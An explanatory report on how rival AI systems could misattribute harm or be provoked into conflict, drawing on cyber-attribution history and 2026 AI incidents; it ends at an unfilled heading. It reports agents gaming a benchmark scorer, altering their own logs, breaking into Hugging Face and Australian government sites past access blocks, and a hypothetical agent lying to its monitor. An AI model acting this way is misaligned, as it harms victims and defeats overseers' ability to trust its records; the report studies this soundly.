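# Misattribution and Catalytic Conflict Among Multiple AI Systems

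## What are misattribution and catalytic conflict, and why might rival AI systems face them?

Misattribution means blaming the wrong party for a harmful event or mistaking an accident for a deliberate act. A catalytic conflict is one that a third party deliberately starts or worsens between two others. States have worried about both for decades, and Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a nuclear exchange that an outsider sets off between two great powers. Researchers now ask whether powerful AI systems with different goals could face the same problems. No war between AI systems has occurred, so the case for worrying about one rests on the record of human conflicts, formal models, experiments with language models and a small number of incidents, several of them from 2026.

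### A lost data centre

Suppose two AI factions, A and B, draw on the same region's electricity and computing power. An AI faction here means one AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, with its own goals and the power to harm others. A and B compete, but they have an understanding that neither will tamper with the other's equipment. Then the cooling fails in one of A's data centres and the building burns. A's records fit four explanations. The cooling software may have had a bug, a human employee with a grudge may have changed the settings, or B may have broken the understanding. Another faction, C, may also have caused the failure and left traces of B's tools, hoping that A would attack B and both would come out weaker.

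Attribution means finding out which story is true and whether anyone meant the harm. If A wrongly blames B for the bug, that is misattribution. C's planted traces are a false flag, an act made to look like someone else's work. C is also a provocateur, because it wants A and B to fight, and that fight would be a catalytic conflict. Often, though, the culprit behind a false flag only wants to escape blame.

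Attribution has two layers, causal attribution (finding which system carried out an action) and principal attribution (finding who authorised or controls that system). *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the gap between them for today's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. When an agent probes someone's server, the server's owner gets a record of the requests but learns nothing about who deployed the agent. Similarly, A might trace the fatal command to a machine that B rents and still not know whether B gave the order or a thief had taken over the machine.

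A situation like A's first hours arose on 1 March 2026, when fire broke out at an Amazon Web Services data centre in the United Arab Emirates shortly after US and Israeli attacks on Iran. Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had struck the building, and Middle East Eye's *Amazon cloud services disrupted after 'objects' strike UAE data centre* (2026) called any link to Iran's retaliation unclear. By Monday the company was reporting drone strikes on its sites in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that Iranian drones hit two centres in the UAE directly, while debris from a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain. Confirming the cause took a day even though the likely attacker was obvious, and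 it still left open whether anyone had aimed at the Bahrain site.

### Which mistakes start wars

The table compares the true cause of A's loss with what A concludes. "Risk of mistaken war" means that A has a reason to attack a faction that did nothing to it, though A may not act on that reason.

| True cause | A blames a fault | A blames a human | A blames C | A blames B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Correct | Harmless error | Risk of mistaken war | Risk of mistaken war |
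| Human acting alone | Missed attack | Correct | Risk of mistaken war | Risk of mistaken war |
| Third party (C) | Missed attack | Missed attack | Correct | Risk of mistaken war; catalytic conflict if C planned it |
| Rival (B) | Missed attack | Missed attack | Risk of mistaken war | Correct |

Only one of these errors does no harm between the factions, and it may still harm the innocent employee. Missed attacks keep the peace for the moment. A could avoid every mistaken war by treating each loss as a fault, but its rivals would soon learn that they could sabotage it without retaliation.

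States make all of these errors. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) sorts them into three kinds. In a false alarm, the victim perceives an attack when none occurred. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate a Russian attack. In a detection failure, the victim misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage from within.

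Misidentification, where the victim blames the wrong attacker, came closest to causing bloodshed. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders stole sensitive data from American military networks in an attack that appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

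Some cases can't be placed with confidence in one cell of the table. When a worm reached US war-planning material in 2008, suspicion fell on Russian intelligence. But The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* recounts that others thought the worm was so crude that it could have got there without malicious intent.

### Why there might be several AI factions

All this matters for AI only if several systems have diverging goals and the means to hurt one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how that could happen. It uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' goals partly overlap, so they can gain together and also at one another's expense. An outcome is off the Pareto frontier if some other outcome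 would leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. By this definition, war and the overfishing of a shared lake are both conflicts.

AI systems can have divergent goals even when nothing has gone wrong inside them. Hammond and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Two perfectly aligned systems that serve rival firms or armies will therefore have conflicting goals.

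Goals could also diverge because alignment fails. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein points out that AI systems acquire their goals indirectly through training, sometimes in a form nobody intended, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. Goldstein is writing about conflict between AI and humans, but the argument extends easily to conflict between AI systems, since two systems seeking the same chips are rivals whatever they would use them for.

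Competition in training might make the rivalry worse. If developers select systems for outperforming other systems, one agent's loss becomes another's gain. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that this would favour traits such as vengefulness and spite, though this is conjecture. There is better evidence that some models cooperate more than others. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Hammond and colleagues describe, populations of agents built on three companies' models played a repeated cooperation game over many generations. One population kept cooperating at rates of 80 to 90 percent, a second started near 70 percent and declined, and the third often fell below 60 percent.

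A fair objection to this picture is that there could be fewer factions than agents. A few large models may come to power most AI agents, and copies of one model might share goals, or at least reason so alike that each expects the other to cooperate whenever it does. There would still be more than one faction, because copies can work for different principals. The idea of a faction made up of many agents also has less support than the idea of one built around a single system. Early in 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent with goals of its own that posed an obvious risk.

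The means of doing harm are easier to document. Companies already sell military planning tools that run on language models, and AI systems can attack other AI systems. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Gu and co-authors in which a single doctored image could spread malicious instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents as they interacted normally. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to train a classifier on an overloaded machine. The agent kills a competing program to free computing power, then gives the monitoring system a false explanation. The scenario shows how sabotage and misattribution can occur together, since the false explanation is meant to mislead whoever investigates.

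Some strategists want governments to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford objects that such a regime would lack what made nuclear deterrence effective, and that its weaknesses include limited visibility and difficult attribution.

Language models in rival roles also do not reliably avoid escalating conflicts. Rivera and co-authors (2024) had AI agents run eight simulated nations from a neutral starting point, and all five models they tested escalated in some form, even though peaceful options were available. These were earlier-generation models playing a game, so the result shows that escalation is possible but is weak evidence of how often a current system would choose it.

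In military settings, others can read an error as a deliberate act, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, and some kinds of automation add to the danger by shortening the time for checking. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing the two people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system. False flags may also become easier. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers who use the same AI models and tools will leave the same traces, so any of them can more easily pass for another.

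### The puzzle of costly war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Both would therefore have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in. An explanation of war has to include what stopped them from agreeing, so rivalry and weapons are not enough by themselves.

If the disputed resources are worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and fighting destroys a share *d* of the resources, then A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace gives the two sides an additional *d* to divide. In Goldstein's example, the sides are equally likely to win and fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both.

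Fearon finds two convincing reasons why such a deal can fail. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent them to get better terms. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70 percent while B puts A's chance at 40 percent. A will hold out for 0.56 of the prize and B for 0.48, which adds up to 1.04, more than the whole. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. Fearon accepts a third possible reason, that some prizes cannot be divided, but finds it less compelling because the parties can usually make side payments or take turns.

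Blaming B for the fire can lower the value A puts on peace, even if it doesn't change A's opinion of B's strength. Suppose A reasons that a faction willing to burn one data centre will burn others, at a further loss to A of 0.3, and that a war would prevent this. An equal division is now worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to A, and even 0.6, the most B could offer without preferring war itself, is worth only 0.3. War is worth 0.4, so A prefers to fight. If B is innocent, the equal division is worth the full 0.5 and A should leave B alone. The fire and the figures are invented, but they show how a belief about one event can decide whether A goes to war, even when nothing else changes.

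Fearon argues that a miscalculation does not explain a war if talking could have cleared it up. But B cannot clear up a misattribution just by denying responsibility, because a guilty B would issue the same denial. Fearon was writing about private information on strength and resolve, so applying his argument to B's knowledge of its own innocence stretches it a little, but the same logic holds. B may not even know that it is innocent if it consists of many agents and cannot vouch for all of them.

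To prove its innocence, B might have to open its records and code to a rival, who could use them to find weak points. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AI systems could avoid this kind of problem in ways that human governments can't. Each side could copy itself, let the copies inspect one another, and have them pass back only what the two sides need for a bargain. Clifton adds that this may not work in time, because the first systems able to start a destructive conflict may not yet be able to inspect one another, and a faction that stops to make itself more transparent could fall dangerously behind. Verifying very complex systems may also take too much computation.

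Recent theory has mostly left out the question of blame. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni models two AI systems that bargain over a resource and can choose conflict, among other options, if talks fail. For simplicity, the model assumes only two parties and no private information. DiGiovanni expects private information to make little difference to which remedies for AI conflict look most promising, and that may well be right for disputes over how to divide something. But the model cannot show how a provocation would play out, because with only two parties and no private information, neither can frame anyone else.

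Two other routes to war are easy to confuse with this one. A faction may strike first because it fears that its rival is about to attack. Powell (2006) treats this as a commitment problem, in which the first blow would shift the balance of power so sharply that neither side can rely on the other's promise to hold back. Or a faction may suffer a deliberate attack, correctly identify the attacker and retaliate, in which case better attribution would not have kept the peace.

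## How is a cyberattack traced to its author, and how are investigators misled?

Most of what people know about tracing hostile acts on computer networks comes from investigations of human hackers, so faction A would probably start with the same methods. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes these methods, drawing on published company reports and interviews with analysts. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution reduces uncertainty by degrees, contrary to the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail, and that governments decide when they are certain enough to act.

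### From the first trace to an accusation

An investigation usually starts with a technical sign of a break-in, such as an internet address that attackers have used before, a program whose digital fingerprint matches known malware, or a series of actions that resembles an earlier intruder's. Rid and Buchanan divide the work that follows into three layers. The technical layer covers how the attack worked, the operational layer covers what kind of attacker and campaign were behind it, and the strategic layer covers who was responsible and why. Analysts go back and forth between the layers, and their certainty tends to fall as they move from the technical layer towards the strategic one.

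On the technical side, analysts look at how the intruder got in. The 2011 break-in at the security company RSA began with an email called "2011 Recruitment Plan", which an employee retrieved from the junk folder and opened. Language mistakes in such an email and the choice of recipients are clues. The attacker's tools are also clues, because hackers reuse code to save effort. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of the Stuxnet worm also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two programs shared important modules that were not widely available.

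Most attackers also need infrastructure, such as servers for sending commands. If they rented a server, the provider may have registration records, and a server they own may reveal their location. If they hijacked someone else's machine, investigators trace the attack to its innocent owner first.

Investigators can rule out more suspects by looking at how the operation was run. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the intruders' systems checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break at lunchtime. The target is also evidence, since thieves tend to want credit card numbers and intelligence agencies want military plans. Some attacks also require preparation that few could manage. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz and had to test the worm on the same type of centrifuge, which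 probably ruled out everyone except a few governments.

Motive is harder to establish, because attackers don't always cause the damage they wanted. A minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much worse or an accident during reconnaissance. Investigators can rarely tell which from the code, so they need other sources. In the Moonlight Maze case, which came to light in 1998, intruders took data from the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions. A military task force also used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which it checked for newly installed communications equipment. That material allowed investigators to blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

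Whether to name the culprit is then a political decision. Publishing evidence can expose secret sources, so officials often say little. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, described a virus that had struck Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and a few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's ambitions in cyberspace. He never connected the two, but the press inferred that he was blaming Iran. Rid and Buchanan favour more openness, partly because outside experts can then improve on the findings. They also point out that the effort put into an investigation depends on the damage, so a victim that notices little harm may never pay for one.

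### Which evidence is cheap to forge

A false flag works only if investigators rely on evidence the forger planted, and some kinds of evidence are very easy to plant. Rid and Buchanan say language traces and working hours are easy to fake, though analysts widely use both. The table shows how easy other kinds of evidence are to fake and how much investigators rely on them.

| Evidence | What it may suggest | What a forger needs |
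|---|---|---|
| Claim of responsibility | The attacker's identity and motive | A name and somewhere to post it |
| Language settings, slang, working hours | Nationality or location | Changed settings, some language skill, a shifted schedule |
| Internet address | Country or organisation | A rented or hijacked machine in the right place |
| Code shared with earlier malware | The same authors | A copy of that malware, or its source code if the match is deep |
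| Another group's working servers and keys | That the group is in control | A successful break-in against that group |
| Rare knowledge of the target | One of very few possible attackers | The same knowledge |
| Intercepted messages or informants | Who gave the order | Control over what the victim's spies see and hear |

A single clue that is easy to fake therefore proves little. Several clues that agree are stronger evidence if a forger would have had to fake each one separately. According to Rid and Buchanan, the most convincing published evidence usually comes from attackers' mistakes. One leader of the hacking collective Anonymous was exposed because he once forgot to switch on the software that hid his internet address, but a clever forger could stage a mistake like that.

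Investigators can also mislead themselves. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials discovering that a few Shia activists inside the country had carried out the attack on the oil company. Officials prejudiced against Shia activists might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if there was little evidence of a link. They would have correctly identified who carried out the attack (causal attribution) but wrongly blamed Iran for ordering it (principal attribution).

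### Four false trails

An investigation can go wrong even when nobody has forged evidence. Americans first blamed Iraq for the 1998 intrusions code-named Solar Sunrise because of two facts (National Security Archive, 2023). The intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the only gateways into Iraq, and they had struck just as the United States was sending some 2,000 Marines to the Gulf. Both facts were correct, but neither identified the intruders.

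The intruders had hidden their origin by connecting through several machines, and legal restrictions slowed investigators. John Hamre, then deputy defence secretary, recalled in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that after about a week officials believed they were probably dealing with ordinary hackers. The overseas connection kept them from being sure. Harvard University handed over system records, and the owner of another machine on the route agreed to stop trimming its logs. On 25 February the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, according to Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998). An older Israeli teenager had guided them. Investigators had taken about three weeks to correct the error, during a military build-up against the wrong suspect.

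The attackers who interrupted the French broadcaster TV5Monde's broadcasts in April 2015 posed as jihadists, posting messages on its website under the name "Cybercaliphate". The headline of one early report, *Islamic State hacks French TV station's broadcasts, websites* (2015), blamed Islamic State, although the text mentioned only people claiming allegiance to the group. The disguise led French authorities to believe they were dealing with terrorism, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*.

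Two months later, DW relayed a French magazine's report that investigators now suspected APT28, a group of Russian hackers. Some of the new evidence was no harder to fake than the earlier evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde* says that someone had typed the code in Cyrillic during business hours in Moscow and St Petersburg, although the attack also resembled APT28's previous work.

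The Social Media Monthly's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* lists three explanations that the security company Trend Micro still considered possible: two separate groups had broken in, APT28 had passed information to jihadists, or APT28 had posed as jihadists. The company thought it highly unlikely that APT28 had helped jihadists, since the group had itself targeted Islamic extremists. But such a noisy attack would also have been extremely out of character for APT28.

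France did not officially blame Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, until April 2025, ten years after the attack, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). The delay reflects the politics of accusing Russia more than the difficulty of the forensics. The Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference* reported that this was France's first such statement about the hacking group APT28.

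A more elaborate deception followed at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. On 9 February, the day of the opening ceremony, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Games. SecurityWeek reported that analysts had found links to North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. By 14 February, Recorded Future had warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) that such a mixture might indicate a false flag.

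The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. The security company Kaspersky found that the part of the malware that erased files had exactly the same "Rich header" as a known Lazarus program. A Rich header is a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools write into a program, listing the tools used to build it. Identical headers suggest that two programs came from the same developers.

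Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match on 13 February but thought it too good to be true, so they compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the program's start-up code could have come only from Visual Studio 2010, and the program referred to a Microsoft file that did not exist in the days of Visual Studio 6. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The analysts also found another version of the eraser, apparently built in a hurry after the attack began, in which the attackers seemed to have forgotten to fake the header.

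Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the attacker. In March, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still left authorship open, though it noted that some of the attackers' methods matched those of Sofacy, another name for APT28. By late February, *Russia’s GRU military intelligence agency hacked Olympics Computers* (Paganini, 2018) and other reports had already said that the GRU had posed as North Korea.

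Formal charges came 32 months after the attack, in October 2020, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* accused members of the GRU's Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm and treat as separate from APT28. If the charges are correct, Kaspersky's tentative lead pointed to the right country but probably the wrong group. The department thanked several technology companies and Britain's intelligence services for their help, but its announcement did not explain how investigators had traced the officers.

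Turla, another group with suspected links to Russian intelligence, stole other hackers' tools instead of imitating them. In November 2017, *Turla group using Neuron and Nautilus tools alongside Snake malware* (2017), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described Neuron and Nautilus as tools that Turla was using against the UK. Almost two years later, the NSA and NCSC (2019) reported that both tools were very likely Iranian in origin. The Iranians had almost certainly not known that Turla was using them.

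The agencies worked this out by comparing many victims. On some machines, someone using an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed the software, and Turla had connected to it later, which required the right cryptographic keys. A log recovered from one victim showed Turla scanning more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian back doors. This suggests that Turla was not working with the Iranians, since a partner could have asked them where the back doors were. Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's systems and copied lists of its victims.

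A victim who recognised the tools as Iranian might have blamed Iran for Russian spying, while one who had read the 2017 notice might have blamed Turla for an Iranian break-in. In *Hacking the hackers* (Stubbs, 2019), a senior British intelligence official said that Turla had posed as an adversary its victims would expect. Yet British officials knew of no public incident that anyone had wrongly blamed on Iran as a result. The case is good evidence that one group can pose as another, but it does not show that this led a government to accuse the wrong country.

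### When the attacker is an AI agent

Identifying a human hacker can reveal the organisation behind an attack. Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike connected the online name "cpyy" to a man in Shanghai, found his photo album and recognised a Chinese army building in the pictures. An AI agent leaves no personal traces of this kind. Causal attribution may lead to a running program, and the investigator then has to start again to find out who, if anyone, wanted the harm.

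The agent's owner is an obvious suspect but may not have intended any harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. In another of its examples, an agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page and starts sending out private data, so the person to blame is whoever planted the instruction. Agents on long tasks may also adopt intermediate goals that their owners never specified. Asking who benefits is sensible when the suspect is a state, but with an agent it could lead an investigator to someone who never ordered the attack.

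Some familiar clues would also become less useful if an AI system carried out the attack. Investigators could infer little from its working hours, since software can run all night, or from its fluent Russian, since a model can write in dozens of languages. It remains an open question whether AI investigators could make up for these losses.

The remaining evidence is often split between the victim and the company hosting the attacker's AI model. Many of the most capable agents run on models hosted by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The host can log a model's inputs and outputs and the account using it, but only the victim sees the attack itself. The 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, for instance, was attributed only when the findings of the victim's inquiry and OpenAI's were combined. One proposed remedy is for investigators to plant distinctive text that the host can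 find in its logs.

*Who Owns This Agent?* accepts that investigators can already trace an agent to its owner in individual cases, using platform records, payment trails and legal orders. Doing this for many cases is difficult because each requires its own inquiry across several organisations, while agents can produce incidents at machine speed. The paper compares the problem to cataloguing software flaws. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year, but its backlog still grew.

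Sometimes there is no single culprit to find. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. Responsibility is then spread over many small actions.

Suppose that A's cooling fails whenever extra demand on the local grid exceeds 10 megawatts. Electricity is briefly cheap, and 15 agents with different owners each draw one extra megawatt. Together they cause the fire, but if any one of them had held back, extra demand would still have been 14 megawatts and the cooling would still have failed. With 11 agents, any one of them could have prevented the failure by holding back, so there would be no good reason to single one out.

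If eight of the 15 agents belonged to B, though, a suspicious A might see a coordinated attack. A could test that theory more easily if one organisation controlled all the agents and could collect their logs, but no central authority governs all the agents on the open internet.

### How good attribution is in practice

Many specialists would find this picture too gloomy. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution has long been successful, and that a single mistake may be enough to expose an intruder. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and have attributed much of the significant activity, though the work remains tedious. Some see even the Turla affair as a success. In Computer Weekly's *Alleged state hackers adapting to cover their tracks, says NCSC*, the security strategist Richard Bejtlich points out that three private companies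 had discussed the problem before the government agencies published their findings.

AI agents could leave better evidence than human hackers do. A host's logs may contain every instruction an agent received from its owner and every step the model proposed in reply, and few investigators of human hackers have had a comparable record.

The historical record only partly supports this optimism, because it includes only the deceptions that somebody uncovered. A false flag that fooled everyone would look like a correct attribution, so nobody can count how many there have been. The successes also took time. Even Solar Sunrise, the quickest of the four cases to resolve, took three weeks, which would be far too long for a faction that expects another attack within the hour. Rid and Buchanan themselves warn that political events may outpace an investigation, and that less time means worse attribution.

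Secret sources may not be available either. Rid and Buchanan think only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, and an AI faction might not have informants inside its rivals. The host's logs help only if the host is honest, which *Who Owns This Agent?* assumes. The paper's method also does not cover agents that run entirely on their owners' machines. A faction strong enough to threaten its rivals might well run its own models, and it would then hold the best evidence of its own guilt or innocence.

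## What have real incidents involving AI shown?

In three cases from 2026, people had to make sense of a harmful or alarming event involving AI before they knew its cause. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and for about a week neither company knew OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI's models had also entered Australian government websites in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. CNN reported that, in the third case, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo led US forces to prepare to board it. None of these was a conflict between AI factions, and no victim retaliated against the wrong party.

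### The intruder at Hugging Face

Developers use Hugging Face to share AI models and datasets. The activity behind the break-in there ran from 9 to 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions. The table shows how each company's understanding of the break-in changed.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
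|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Detects and stops an intruder | Does not know that its models are involved |
| 16 July | Announces that an AI agent broke in, model unknown | Has not connected its tests with the break-in |
| 17 July | Still does not know whose agent it was | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | Still does not know | Finds its models misbehaving, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
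| 20 July | Learns that OpenAI's models may be responsible | Finds evidence that they may be responsible |
| 21 July | Says it believes OpenAI meant no harm | Publicly accepts responsibility |

The intruder's choice of targets puzzled Hugging Face from the start. According to an account relayed in OODA Loop's *How the Futuristic Hack by Rogue OpenAI Models Unfolded*, the logs showed the intruder looking only at cybersecurity datasets, and Thomas Wolf, the company's chief science officer, thought a human attacker would want something to sell. That was a good reason to doubt that the intruder was a thief, but it would not have ruled out an intelligence agency, which might want such data for its own hackers.

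On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses implied that an attacker had chosen the model for the intrusion. Hugging Face had some grounds for thinking so, since the intruder had taken credentials and its traces included decoy activity. The company told the police but named no suspect.

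Hugging Face was right that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but no person had directed it to. The models had left a test environment at OpenAI, where staff were measuring their hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The agents were trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had not intended, so whether this counts as an accident depends on whose intentions matter. Principal attribution is also unclear, because OpenAI controlled the models but had not authorised the attack.

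OpenAI took even longer to understand its own part. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can exploit software flaws, but had no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. The behaviour that set off the alert was separate from the events that led to the break-in, so OpenAI found out what its models had done at Hugging Face while investigating something else. It might have taken much longer if the agents had caused no further trouble after 13 July. The company has conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

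### What joined the two investigations

On 20 July, outsiders were still thinking about hostile hackers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the incident as an early example of defenders using AI against adversaries' AI, and mentioned that nation-state hackers and cybercriminals were starting to develop such tools.

That same day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account that the agents had used for storage at another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they were already invalid, because the intruder had used them in the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

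According to OpenAI's report, the matching credentials only made a common incident possible. Two separate intruders can hold the same stolen password. But Hugging Face's own inquiry had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. An intruder could have planted the server's name to incriminate OpenAI, but planting matching evidence in OpenAI's internal records too would have been much harder. The combined evidence was therefore far stronger than anything Hugging Face held alone.

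OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first accounts still differed over how the models got in. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, though it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its police complaint.

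It took another five weeks to explain why the agents had done it. OpenAI first said that they had gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers. Then, at OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer into accepting those answers.

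The agents had also put a lot of work into altering the logs of their own actions to deceive the scorer. Investigators still worked out what had happened, but the tampering shows that a host's records can be unreliable even when the host is honest, because the suspect may have been able to edit them.

Hugging Face also revised its account of third parties on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. The agents had exploited an outside testing tool that was named after CyberGym, another benchmark, but an unknown third party had set it up and named it. A reader who relied on the name could have blamed people who were not involved.

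### If the model had been Chinese

On 3 August the security expert Schneier asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the same intrusion. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. He also asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab.

In Schneier's hypothetical, the intrusion is the same, but people are less willing to believe it was an accident. Delangue accepted almost at once that OpenAI had acted in good faith, and the two companies already worked together. If a Chinese company had truthfully given the same explanation, American officials might have taken it for a cover story. Like B after the fire, the company might have had to expose its weak points to a rival to prove its innocence.

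This is one expert's untested prediction, and a crisis need not end in retaliation. But the events of July show that a model's nationality can be a poor guide to who is using it. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* recounts that the company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. An American company was running a Chinese model to defend itself against American ones. If the intruder had also been using GLM-5.2, investigators would have learned almost nothing about who was behind the attack by identifying the model.

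### Australia learns three months later

The Australian case began before the Hugging Face break-in but came to light afterwards. The AI Incident Database dates it to 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it reportedly got past repeated access blocks on a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials said that the agent had reached non-public files and written files to an internal server, but that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

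OpenAI did not know about this in June either. It found out in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review its models' activity. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company delayed telling the government because it wanted to give a full account. It sent a notice to a generic government inbox on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable".

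Five days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

This incident could have become dangerous without anyone trying to mislead officials. If Australian officials had discovered the intrusion in June, they would have seen someone get past repeated blocks at a health agency and leave files on its server, which could easily look like spying or preparation for sabotage. They would not have been able to see that the agent was doing a harmless research task. OpenAI could not have corrected the mistake before mid-August, because it did not yet know that its own model was involved.

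For the next few weeks OpenAI did know, and the risk was that officials would trace the agent to the company before its notice arrived and see its silence as concealment. This is a reason to report such incidents quickly, even with an incomplete account. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The models had also entered sites belonging to New South Wales' crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. But it was not always clear what counted as an intrusion. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI did not consider a fourth incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, serious enough to disclose, because the activity seemed consistent with public access. A government already alarmed by three break-ins might have interpreted the same activity as reconnaissance.

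Australia also depended on AI companies to say what their models had done. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive apologised again at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, while Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Anthropic may well be correct, but its assurance rested on its own records.

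### The Chinese ship

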